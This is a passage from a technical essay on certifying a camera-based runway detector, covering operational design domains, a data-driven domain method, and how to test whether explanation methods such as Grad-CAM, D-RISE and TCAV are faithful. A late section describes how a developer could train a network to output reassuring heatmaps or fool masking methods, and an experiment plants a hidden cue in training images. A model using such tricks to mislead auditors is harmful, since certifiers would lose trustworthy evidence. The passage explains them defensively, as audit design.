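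The list does identify difficult images, at least for the algorithms its makers tested. Zendel and colleagues marked the hazards in two well-known datasets for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras, and compared six popular algorithms. Overall, the hazards clearly lowered performance relative to the average. This 2015 test concerned stereo matching, so it is weak evidence about which entries cause problems for a modern runway detector. The list has since grown to more than 1000 entries, according to Zendel's thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. Zendel (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, added 136 hazards for cameras combined with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

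An applicant would go through the entries and decide what to do with each relevant one. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024), which covers a camera that looks for intruding drones, separates edge cases, which stay in the domain and need deliberate testing, from outliers, which the applicant removes from it. A drone painted green to hide against grass is an edge case. The paper treats a distant airliner that looks like a small drone as an outlier, and proposes making it rare by not installing the camera near airports. Without such a rule, removing a condition from the document does not keep it out of the camera's view.

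### From words to measurements

Belcaid and colleagues also published part of their ODD, for a system with a ground-based camera and flying targets. The table lists some of the conditions for the whole system next to related constraints on the images, which shows how engineers connect a described condition to something they can measure in an image.

| Aspect | Whole system | Images |
|---|---|---|
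| Size of the drone | 0.5 m to 1 m | 20 to 400 px², with 95% between 20 and 100 px² |
| Light | Sunny to slightly cloudy, 6 am to 10 pm | Mean brightness within a preset range |
| Surroundings | Urban, suburban or countryside | Main patterns in the image repeat over more than 20 pixels |
| Position | No assumption about where the drone appears | Drones spread evenly across the image |

The position row helped the team find a problem in its first dataset, where 70% of the objects lay in a narrow area at the centre of the image. A network trained on it might have learned to detect drones only there and to miss them as they entered from the side. The team made new images with the drones in other places, and this and other changes more than tripled the size of the dataset.

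The units in the size row are unclear. Belcaid and colleagues conclude that the data comply because almost 95% of the boxes around the objects are smaller than 100 × 100 pixels. Read literally, that is 10,000 px², a hundred times the ODD's limit of 100 px². They may have meant side length in both places, but they would have to settle this before a certifier could accept the check.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* gives a full domain table for an airborne collision-avoidance program that tells pilots to climb, descend or turn. The table covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 ft, airspeeds from 0 to 600 knots and up to 0.06 other aircraft per square nautical mile. These limits can be tested, but the weather row can't be, because it excludes any "adverse conditions" without giving a threshold. For the vertical part of the program, the paper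 also converts altitude into the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, because the network never uses absolute altitude.

A translation of this kind lets engineers sort their images by condition and see which conditions are missing. One of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) made this point. Another could not say whether to divide the possible scenes with child pedestrians by the size of the child in the image, by the surroundings or by something else. The French project PRISSMA proposes a metric for every attribute in its taxonomy, which helps with rain or road width, but it is harder to see what single number would capture the variety of children.

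### When the description leaves an attribute out

Shakeri's example of a domain has three statements: the vehicle drives on motorways, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. It does not mention rain, so whether the vehicle may drive in the rain depends on a convention that people often leave unstated.

ASAM OpenODD, an industry format for writing ODDs, makes explicit whether an ODD includes conditions that its description omits. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that the restrictive mode excludes them and the permissive mode includes them. Users can choose a mode for the whole description or for one attribute. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which develops a formal language for ODDs, does not yet cover the permissive mode. The aviation framework assumes that unlisted attributes have no effect on the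 system and requires applicants to validate that assumption. Until they do, unlisted attributes are in effect allowed, as in the permissive mode.

For the runway detector, the permissive assumption places every airport with a parallel taxiway inside the declared domain, although nobody has considered taxiways. The restrictive mode can't be applied literally to unlisted attributes, because every landing has some feature that the table omits, such as the colour of the terminal, and would therefore be excluded. A workable compromise is to apply the restrictive mode only to the values of listed attributes. If the table lists dry and wet surfaces, for example, snow is excluded. For attributes without a row, the authority can ask for a second list of those that the applicant considered and left out, with evidence that each has no effect. Anyone reading that list could then challenge the evidence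 about taxiways or see that they were missing.

### Tables of ranges and convex shapes

Once the attributes have numbers, a domain is a region in a space with one dimension per attribute. The most common representation is a table with a range in each row, which describes a box. The aviation framework uses such a table partly because it is easy to read. But in that framework, each value included for one attribute is allowed with every permitted value of every other attribute. The collision-avoidance table therefore allows an aeroplane at 66,000 ft with an airspeed of zero, and the published extract of the drone ODD allows 10 pm under "sunny" conditions. Nobody intended these combinations, but testers who take the tables literally will spend effort on impossible cases and miss real dependencies between attributes.

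A convex polytope is a region bounded by flat faces, which engineers write as a set of linear inequalities. It can express some dependencies between parameters. For example, requiring the distance to the runway to be no greater than the visibility cuts off the corner of the box where the runway would be invisible. A single polytope can't represent curved limits or separate regions, but engineers can join several polytopes.

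If engineers obtain the shape from data by taking the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the samples, it can include untested conditions. Suppose an applicant tests only on clear winter mornings, with the sun at 8° and visibility of 20 km, and on hazy summer days, with the sun at 56° and visibility of 6 km. A convex region that contains two points also contains the straight line between them, so the hull includes a sun elevation of 32° with 13 km of visibility. The detector may well work in those conditions, but nobody has flown in them to test it.

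### A region built from data

Dependencies that come from something as complex as the weather are almost impossible to write down in advance, argue Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. At the German Aerospace Center (DLR) they developed a method that builds the region from recorded conditions instead. Each record is a point x whose coordinates are the attribute values, and the method works as follows:

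1. Engineers sort the records into those that belong to the domain and those that do not. They set some of the domain records aside at random for step 6 and merge duplicates among the rest, so that a condition does not gain weight merely because the recorder stored it many times.
2. Every remaining domain record i gets a local affinity a_i(x), a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. In one dimension it is exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance from the record and w is the width of the bell.
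3. The spacing of the data sets the widths. The largest width is √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbouring records, where N is their number. For 1000 records that is about 2.6 gaps. Isolated records get much narrower bells.
4. The total affinity combines all the local ones: a(x) = 1 − (1 − a_1(x)) × (1 − a_2(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x)).
5. If the total affinity is too high at a record from outside the domain, the program narrows the bell that contributes most there and checks again, until every such record falls below a set limit.
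6. The records set aside in step 1 determine the threshold. If engineers accept wrongly excluding 10% of future domain records and have 99 records in reserve, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among them. A condition x is inside the region if a(x) reaches the threshold.

A landing whose conditions lie near two records, with local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and practically none from the others, has a total affinity of 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, the landing is inside the domain, although neither record alone would have been enough. The drawback is that many weak contributions can admit a condition that no record closely resembles. For example, twenty distant records with an affinity of 0.1 each give 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88.

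Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial regions of known shape, using 1000 records and a fixed threshold of 0.5. They divided the area shared by the reconstructed and true regions by the total area the two covered, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. For a region made of two separate discs, the method scored 0.855 and the convex hull 0.488. For a banana-shaped region, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. On a ring, the hull scored slightly higher, 0.898 against 0.892, but its errors lay deeper inside the hole.

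The convex hull is a weak baseline. Kernel density estimation, an established statistical technique, ranked points slightly better than the DLR method on all the two-dimensional shapes, and Christensen and colleagues do not claim better accuracy. They stress two properties that matter more in an approval: the method always produces the same region from the same data, whatever their order, and it guarantees the limit at known outside points. In a five-dimensional test, the fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly admitted 86% of the points outside the true region, which shows how much the result depends on calibrating the threshold in step 6.

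The aviation case used the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. Earlier research had given ranges for the domain, so the team could check its regions against them, using a million test points for each part. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of domain records, more than 99% of the points the method accepted were in the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the known domain's points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded flights had not covered the rest.

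In another test, the team removed a block of dangerous states from the vertical data, those with at most 300 ft of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach. The convex hull admitted 54.7% of the points in that block. The DLR method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% when the block's records were supplied as examples of points outside the domain.

The method would be harder to apply to a camera than to the recorded states, which are short lists of numbers such as altitude difference and time to closest approach. Even some of these attributes don't suit the method. It treats headings of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°, and it treats differences between the codes for previous advisories as distances. Wet and dry runways would need codes too, and the choice of codes would change the region.

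### Why data do not show that the system works

None of the six steps uses the neural network's output. If the applicant replaced the runway detector with a worse one, the region would stay the same. Five hundred varied images of low sun on a wet runway would place that combination inside the region even if the detector got every image wrong. The known answer in the aviation case was also a set of declared ranges, so the 99% measures agreement with those ranges, not how often the collision-avoidance networks were right.

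Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the region includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and leaves out safe conditions that don't. They therefore offer it as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case. An authority can best use the region to check the experts' table. If the table includes conditions outside the region, the applicant has declared conditions for which it has little or no data. If the region extends beyond the table, the experts may have set a range too narrowly.

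An applicant could try to account for the detector's errors by labelling every image it gets wrong as outside the domain. But step 5 guarantees only that the recorded points are excluded, and the team has not tested how mislabelled records affect the method. The applicant would also have to translate the resulting region back into words before a crew could use it.

### The grid for the runway detector

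For these reasons our invented applicant stays with a table and divides each range into bands. This loses detail within a band, but people can count the resulting cells, name them and assign test flights to them. The bands cover the conditions in which crews may use the detector, so they start at 5 km of visibility and a sun elevation of 6°. A value on a boundary belongs to the higher band. All values are invented.

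| Attribute | Bands | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | Four equal bands up to the permitted distance | Aircraft position and surveyed runway coordinates |
| Sun elevation | Low (6° to 15°), medium (15° to 40°), high (above 40°) | Date, time and position |
| Visibility | Low (5 to 8 km), medium (8 to 15 km), high (above 15 km) | Airport weather report |
| Surface | Dry, wet | Runway condition report |
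| Markings | Fresh, worn | Comparison with reference photographs |

Combining the bands gives the 144 cells. Because the permitted distance depends on visibility, the applicant divides it into four equal bands, each 1.5 km long in medium and high visibility and 1 km long in low visibility. All 144 cells therefore belong to the declared domain. With fixed bands ending at 1, 2, 4 and 6 km, the farthest band would lie outside the domain in low visibility, making 12 of the cells meaningless.

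The solution makes the runway's size in the image differ with visibility, even within the same band. A runway's width in pixels is the camera's focal length in pixels times the real width, divided by the distance. With a focal length of 2000 pixels, a runway 45 m wide is 15 pixels wide at 6 km. In the farthest band, the runway is 15 to 20 pixels wide in good visibility but 22.5 to 30 pixels wide in low visibility. The two cells therefore differ in apparent runway size as well as weather, so the applicant should record the pixel width with every image.

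Going through CV-HAZOP would also reveal that the attributes omit the sun's direction. Sun elevation does not show whether the sun is in front of the aircraft, where it shines into the lens, or behind it. Adding three bands for direction would raise the number of cells from 144 to 432, and adding a yes-or-no attribute for a parallel taxiway would raise it to 864. The applicant instead keeps the 144 cells and records both attributes in each image's label. It thereby claims that neither changes the detector's behaviour enough to need its own cells, and the authority can use the labels to check that claim.

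## Choosing an explanation method and testing whether it is faithful

Ordinary testing can refute our invented applicant's claim about taxiways and the sun's direction only if the test images happen to include cases where the claim fails. An explanation might refute it sooner, for example by showing that the output depends on the edge of a taxiway. But this finding is useful only if the explanation is faithful, and the applicant has to test that without guidance from EASA's objectives.

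### Heatmaps from inside the network

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate a heatmap from the inside of a convolutional network, a common type of image network. Such a network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers. Each number records how strongly some learned pattern appears at that place. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, y the score of the output to explain, and Z the number of positions in the grid. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, which is the average rate at which the score rises as the map's values rise:

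w_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 3, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and this is the heat. Where their values are 1 and 6, the sum is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so the heat is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative sums because these probably belong to other objects in the picture.

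Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, but its maps are coarse. In two of the networks its makers used, the map had 14 × 14 positions, so on an image 224 pixels wide, each position is 16 pixels wide. The invented runway is only 15 pixels wide at 6 km, so a map that coarse could not separate the near end of the runway from the lights in front of it.

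Detectors are also harder to explain because they report many objects at once, each with a box. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) used Grad-CAM to explain the detector YOLOv3's detection of one person in a group. The heatmap highlighted the other people too, because a single feature map in that network holds the results for many objects. At an airport with two parallel runways, an applicant could not tell which runway such a map explained.

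### Heatmaps from hiding parts of the image

Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, D-RISE, ignores the inside of the network. It builds on *RISE*, in which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) hid random parts of an image and watched how a classifier's answer changed. The version for detectors works as follows:

1. The program draws several thousand random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, typically 16 × 16, in which every square has a 50% chance of staying visible, and the program then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image.
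2. It runs the detector on each masked image and collects all the candidate boxes.
3. It compares every candidate with the detection to explain, multiplying three numbers: the overlap of the two boxes (their shared area divided by the total area they cover), the similarity of their class probabilities, and the detector's confidence that the candidate box contains any object. The best candidate's product becomes the mask's weight.
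4. The heatmap is the sum of all masks, each multiplied by its weight.

If the best candidate under a mask has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object confidence of 0.5, the mask's weight is their product, 0.36. Areas that are consistently visible under high-weight masks appear hot in the heatmap.

The overlap term matters for the runway detector, whose most dangerous error is a high-confidence box in the wrong place. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), a comparison of four such methods for industrial safety, notes that RISE and a similar method, LIME, mainly explain an object's class and don't address its position.

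D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because the user can supply any box as the target. In one photograph, YOLOv3 missed a backpack, yet the heatmap for the backpack's box highlighted its straps, which suggests that the network responded to the straps but lost the object at a later step. Missed runways matter most to someone looking for a domain boundary, and a gradient-based method has no output to start from when the detector misses one.

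### From one output to the domain

Each heatmap explains one output for one image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes two cat pictures whose heatmaps give the ears different brightness. These heatmaps do not show how much ears matter for recognising cats in general. Similarly, a convincing heatmap of one landing on a wet runway is not evidence of how the system handles other landings on wet runways.

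To support a claim about a domain, the applicant has to reduce many heatmaps to numbers and compare them across attributes. It could mark the runway, the approach lights and any taxiway in each image, calculate the share of heat that falls on each, and average the shares within a cell. Suppose the approach lights receive 10% of the heat in high visibility and 45% in low visibility (invented numbers). Engineers could then test the prediction that the detector will miss runways without approach lights when visibility is low.

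D-RISE makes this slow. With 5000 masks, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 on a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 50 images from each of the 144 cells would take 140 hours.

Average heatmaps can also mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped, aligned and averaged the heatmaps of all detections in each category. For sinks, the average was hot above the box, where the tap usually is, although the labels did not count the tap as part of the sink. For giraffes, the average overlaid animals facing left with animals facing right. An average over a cell could blend landings where the detector uses the lights with landings where it uses the runway edges. The applicant should therefore also report the spread, or group similar heatmaps before averaging them.

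Even a good summary of heatmaps shows only where in an image the evidence lies. Haze and low sun affect the whole image, so no part of a heatmap corresponds to visibility or sun elevation.

### Concept scores

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to investigate properties that people can name, such as "wet surface". The applicant collects a few dozen photographs of wet surfaces and a set of random photographs, and records the network's internal values at a chosen layer for each one. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the wet examples.

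For an image x, let f(x) be its internal values at the layer and h the rest of the network, which turns those values into an output score. The sensitivity to the concept is the slope of the score in the direction of v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of images in a class X for which this slope is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in X)

If a step towards "wet" raises the runway score in 30 of 100 landing images, the TCAV score is 0.3. A score of 0.5 means no consistent influence. Any set of photographs produces a vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random images and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

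TCAV is attractive to an authority because its concepts can be the attributes of the declared domain, and one score covers a whole class of images. But the score counts only the direction of a concept's influence, not its size. A concept that slightly lowers the detector's runway score in every image gets the same TCAV score of 0 as one that makes the detector fail. TCAV can therefore help in choosing which attributes to test more thoroughly, but it can't locate the visibility at which the detector stops working.

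*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes how these vectors can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, or dependent on where the concept appears in the image. All three problems could affect the runway detector. If most of the wet-runway photographs show a low sun, for example, the vector will mix the two conditions. The runway's position and size in the image also change throughout the approach.

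A newer approach takes the concepts from the network itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford group trained a network to find the corners of a runway and split its internal values into 512 recurring components. They call a component "contentful" if it behaves similarly across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and "stylistic" if it doesn't. The network's final step put almost all its weight on contentful components. The group also built a monitor that checks whether enough useful components are active in an image. Using only 34 of the components, the monitor scored 0.96 on an artificial test set, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

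This is close to our invented case, and the group explicitly links it to EASA's guidance. However, a component can behave similarly across four image sources without being relevant to the runway. Approach lights look similar in all four, so a component for them could count as contentful even if the detector relied on them as a shortcut.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns which value would have led to approval. For images, a program searches for an altered image x′ that differs as little as possible from the original x but changes the detector's output.

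When a program searches for the smallest image change that alters a detector's output, the usefulness of the result depends on which changes are allowed. If the program may alter any pixel, it will often find a faint pattern of noise that no camera would record. To learn about the domain, engineers restrict the search to changes in an attribute, using a simulator or an image generator. They might lower the sun in steps while keeping the runway and the weather the same. If the detector finds the runway with the sun at 10° and misses it at 9°, a boundary lies between those two angles, and engineers can state an operating condition in the same units.

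This family addresses the boundary more directly than any other, but each series of images covers only one line through the domain. A different airport or a wetter surface might move the limit to 12°. The result also depends on the simulator, whose glare may differ from real glare, so the applicant needs real images from both sides of the supposed boundary. Lowering the sun also lengthens shadows and changes colours, and the series alone doesn't show which change caused the failure.

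### Explanations with a guarantee

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. It can be used to explain an output by searching for a sufficient set of pixels, meaning that as long as those pixels keep their values, the output stays the same for every permitted value of the others.

A toy detector has three input pixels, a, b and c, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It reports a runway if 3a + b + c is at least 2.5. In an image where all three equal 1, fixing a at 1 is enough to guarantee that report, because the sum is at least 3 whatever b and c are. Fixing both b and c at 1 is not enough, because the sum falls to 2 when a is 0.

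For a real network, a program starts with every pixel fixed and frees one group at a time. After each step, a verifier tries to prove that the output can't change. If it fails, the program fixes that group again. Freeing the pixels of a 224 × 224 image one by one would take 50,176 attempts. Dividing the image into 256 square patches reduces this to 256 attempts, though each may still be slow. Fresz and colleagues note that the computational complexity of real neural networks often makes formal methods hard to apply.

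A proof that a set of pixels is sufficient can be evidence against the detector. If the set contains only approach lights, and the permitted changes include painting out the runway, the detector would still report a runway after that change. The proof covers only one image and the permitted changes to it. If each pixel may vary by 2% of its brightness, the guarantee excludes thick haze. Letting pixels take any value means the guarantee has to hold for countless images of pure noise, and the smallest sufficient set may then be most of the picture. Other sets may also be sufficient, so the proof doesn't show that the pixels in this one were necessary.

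### Randomising the weights

If a method explains what a network has learned, its results should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomizing the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and comparing the heatmaps at each stage. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM barely did. Guided Backpropagation is a popular method that discards negative values on its way back through the network. The maps that barely changed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training.

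In a companion test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95% of the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, although those networks had learned no general connection between a digit's shape and its label. An authority that judges heatmaps by eye could accept these.

Whether a method passes the test depends partly on how similarity is measured and which images are used. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, but a rank correlation that accounted for positive and negative values fell to about zero. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

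Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four gradient methods on three detectors and scored by eye how the saliency maps changed. On EfficientDet-D0, all four methods got the top score of 7. On the older Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. The outcome depended more on the detector than on the method, so an applicant can't rely on a method having passed on someone else's detector. The evidence is limited because the weight test used 15 images, and the paper reports Faster R-CNN as passing in one passage and failing in another.

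Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE also passes, but a pass means little for a method that works by masking the image. A detector with random weights finds nothing sensible under any mask, so its heatmap will almost certainly differ from the trained detector's. The test can rule out a method, but it can't show that the heatmap marks the right pixels.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If the pixels that a heatmap marks as important do matter, removing them should quickly weaken the detection. The deletion test removes pixels from hottest to coolest and plots the detector's response. A smaller area under the curve indicates a more faithful heatmap. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

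For YOLOv3's detections on a standard set of everyday photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Hottest point inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.456 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.405 | 52% |
| D-RISE | 0.044 | 0.562 | 97% |

D-RISE scores best on every measure, but on deletion it barely beats the plain gradient, whose maps Petsiuk and colleagues consider useless for explaining a single detection. The deletion test may therefore be weak at separating good maps from bad ones. It also resembles the way D-RISE builds its heatmaps, which could favour D-RISE. The last column is a valid test only if the detector uses the object itself. As its makers acknowledge, a faithful map of a biased detector should highlight the context instead, so an authority shouldn't treat heat on the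 runway as a sign of faithfulness.

Researchers disagree about what the deletion test measures. An image with blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may fail because of the blacked-out pixels rather than the missing evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reviews two proposed remedies. Hooker and colleagues also removed the hot pixels from the training images and retrained the network, so that blacked-out pixels were no longer unusual. Several heatmap methods then did little better than a random ranking of pixels. But the retrained network may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. A later method, ROAD, keeps the original network and replaces the removed pixels with natural-looking values.

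Neither remedy is enough for an approval. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that the result depends on the size of the removed pieces, the values that replace them and the output score. The applicant should choose these settings in advance and show that the ranking of methods stays the same under at least two kinds of replacement.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that most faithfulness tests check whether an explanation shows why a model predicted "husky", and neglect whether it shows why the model predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". Deleting a long strip of asphalt will lower the runway detector's score whether the strip is a runway or a taxiway. To find out what distinguishes the two, the tester has to measure the difference between the runway score and the taxiway score.

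### Repeating the explanation under small changes

Two nearly identical images that get the same answer should normally get similar explanations. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites work by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues in which changes designed to alter the heatmaps did so even though they were too small to see. Kim and colleagues mention a more ordinary case, in which adding a constant to all pixel values changed some maps considerably.

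The applicant can repeat each explanation after shifting the image by one pixel, changing its brightness by 1% and adding normal camera noise. It then keeps only the cases in which the detector's output stays the same and compares their heatmaps by rank correlation. A low correlation means that either the explanation method is fragile or the network reaches the same output in a different way. In both cases, the applicant has no basis for a statement about the surrounding cell.

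Methods that use random sampling also need to be repeated on the unchanged image. D-RISE, for example, gives a slightly different map for each set of masks. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces a more serious instability in TCAV to its yes-or-no counting of images. Suppose a concept has almost no influence, so that the slope S(x) is 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the next. The image then counts as 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Using more example photographs makes the concept vector steadier but doesn't stop these flips. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve on which a slope near zero counts as about one half. With a suitable steepness, and under certain statistical assumptions, the result is the probability that the concept raises the score. An authority that receives ordinary TCAV scores should at least ask for their spread over repeated runs.

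### Planting a known cue

The checks so far cannot compare an explanation with what the network really uses, because nobody knows what that is. To create a case where this was known, Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot on a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images, on the left for one category and on the right for the other, and trained YOLOv3 on these images. On normal images, its accuracy for the two categories fell by 11% and 13% in relative terms, which indicates that it relied on the dots. When the team moved a dot onto empty background, the detector sometimes reported a fire hydrant there, and the heatmap highlighted the dot. The average heatmap for fire hydrants also had a conspicuous spot in the top left corner.

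This is strong evidence that D-RISE can find a small, localised cue. But the team looked for a dot they had planted themselves, and showed examples instead of counting how often the method found it. For a harder test of the runway detector, a certifier could have a third party train ten copies, five of them on images with a grey patch added beside the runway, and ask the applicant's analysts to identify those five. This would measure false alarms as well as successes. The test should also include a diffuse cue, such as a slight colour cast on every runway image, because a method that finds patches may miss it.

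Concept scores have had mixed results in tests with a known answer. Kim and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew approximately how much the network used a concept. TCAV scores closely tracked the known answer, but people who saw heatmaps could not work it out. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) used a two-dimensional example to show that concept vectors from a widely used type of classifier can give arbitrary scores. The model in that example was insensitive to the concept, so the correct score was 0.5. In a second experiment, with artificial bird pictures and a known concept direction, vectors of this type gave noisy sensitivities, which made the TCAV score worse. An applicant therefore has to test the exact method it uses to compute its vectors.

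### Faithfulness can change across the domain

An explanation method may pass every check on clear images but fail in haze. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) examined this using a fixed pedestrian detector, YOLOv8s, and 300 detections from each of two sets of driving recordings, PIE and JAAD. The heatmaps initially appeared most faithful for the lowest-confidence detections. In PIE, the deletion area for D-RISE, where a lower value suggests greater faithfulness, was 0.083 in the lowest-confidence group and 0.200 in the highest.

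The difference came largely from the measure. Suppose deletion lowers the response linearly to half its starting value. If the response starts at 0.8, the average height of the curve is 0.6, and if it starts at 0.2, the average is 0.15. The second heatmap looks four times as faithful, although the response fell by half in both cases. In the audit, the deletion area had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 with the starting response. If haze lowers the starting response, an applicant who compared clear and hazy landings this way could wrongly conclude that its explanations are more faithful in haze.

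Florez-Zela then compared only detections with similar starting responses. In the three middle groups, the areas for PIE were still 0.034 to 0.048 larger than those for JAAD, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The same method on the same detector was therefore less faithful in one set of recordings than in the other. The gap is moderate, and the audit doesn't identify its cause, which could be the size of the pedestrians or the light. The paper also gives the largest share of pixels removed as 0.5 in the text but 0.3 in its parameter table, so anyone repeating the audit would have to ask which is right.

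*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on detectors of faked images and videos from 20 generators. The better a detector was at recognising a generator's fakes, the more faithful its heatmaps were, with a correlation of 0.94. For fakes it couldn't recognise, the heat in a region was unrelated to the effect of removing that region. Deepfake detectors have a different task from runway detectors, and the result needs repeating. But if it also holds for runway detectors, heatmaps are least trustworthy outside the actual domain, where they are most needed to explain failures. The applicant should therefore report faithfulness separately for the cells with many errors.

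Results from detectors may not apply to vision-language models, which process text together with images. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) describes a test that could be a starting point for image networks pretrained with language. The test divides the image into 14 × 14 patches and masks them in steps according to their heat in the explanation's heatmap. It separately measures whether the heat lies on the labelled parts of the object, because no single measure captures the quality of an explanation. If the perception system also takes a written instruction, an image heatmap leaves out that part of the input. The applicant would then have to keep the instruction's wording fixed in the approved product and repeat the checks whenever it changes.

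### When the applicant supplies the explanations

Developers can train a network to produce a reassuring heatmap. Normal training minimises the error on the task. A dishonest developer can add a penalty for differences between the network's heatmap and a desired one, such as a heatmap with all its heat on the runway. Training then adjusts the weights to keep the answers right and also produce the desired heatmap.

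A gradient map can mislead because a gradient measures the slope of the score at one point, and a steep slope there may produce little change in the score. Suppose the score is 2a + 0.001 × sin(10,000b), where a is the brightness of the approach lights and b is the brightness of the runway edges. The score depends almost entirely on a, but its slope is 2 for a and up to 10 for b, so a gradient map can show the runway edges as the main evidence. The deletion test reveals the error, because removing b changes the score by at most 0.002.

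Methods that hide parts of the image can be fooled in a different way. A network can learn to recognise images with blacked-out areas and rely on the runway edges in those images, even though it relies on the lights in flight. D-RISE would then wrongly show that the network uses the runway edges, and a deletion test with similar black areas would appear to confirm this. The dispute about unnatural images therefore matters for security as well as for accuracy. This deception is much harder if the authority replaces the hidden areas with natural-looking content that the developer does not know in advance.

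An applicant can submit misleading evidence without meaning to, because they can choose among methods, layers, mask sizes and example images, and will be tempted to submit the combination that looks best. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in certification and explainable AI and found that practitioners often choose methods for their ease of use. The interviewees saw potential in using explanations to find errors and bias during development, but little in using them to give assurances about safety.

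An authority can reduce the risk with moderate effort. It can have the applicant name the method, settings and selection rule before producing any explanations, much as Florez-Zela fixed the confidence groups in advance. It can then recompute a random sample of the explanations itself on the exact network that will fly, using different masks and replacement values. D-RISE needs only inputs and outputs, so the applicant could keep the weights secret, but the authority could not then run the weight test. If the authority lacks the staff, an independent laboratory could do the recomputation. Heatmaps that only the applicant can produce deserve little weight because no one else can check them.

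### Matching the method to the question

| Certifier's question | Method | Check before relying on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the image led to this runway position? | D-RISE | Deletion with two kinds of replacement; several sets of masks; planted patch |
| Why did the detector miss this runway? | D-RISE with the true runway box as the target | The same checks on missed runways; restore or enhance the suspected evidence and see whether the detection returns |
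| Does the detector rely more on approach lights in low visibility? | Heatmaps summarised by cell | Faithfulness in each cell, comparing detections of similar strength; tests on runways without lights |
| Does a wet surface consistently raise or lower the runway score? | TCAV, preferably with smooth votes | Repeated runs; a concept with a known influence; example photographs that don't mix wet surfaces with low sun |
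| At what sun elevation does the output change? | Series of counterfactual images | Real images on both sides of the limit; repetition at several airports and on wet and dry surfaces |
| Would these pixels alone have produced the output? | Explanation with a formal guarantee | Independent check of the proof; comparison of the permitted pixel changes with real conditions |
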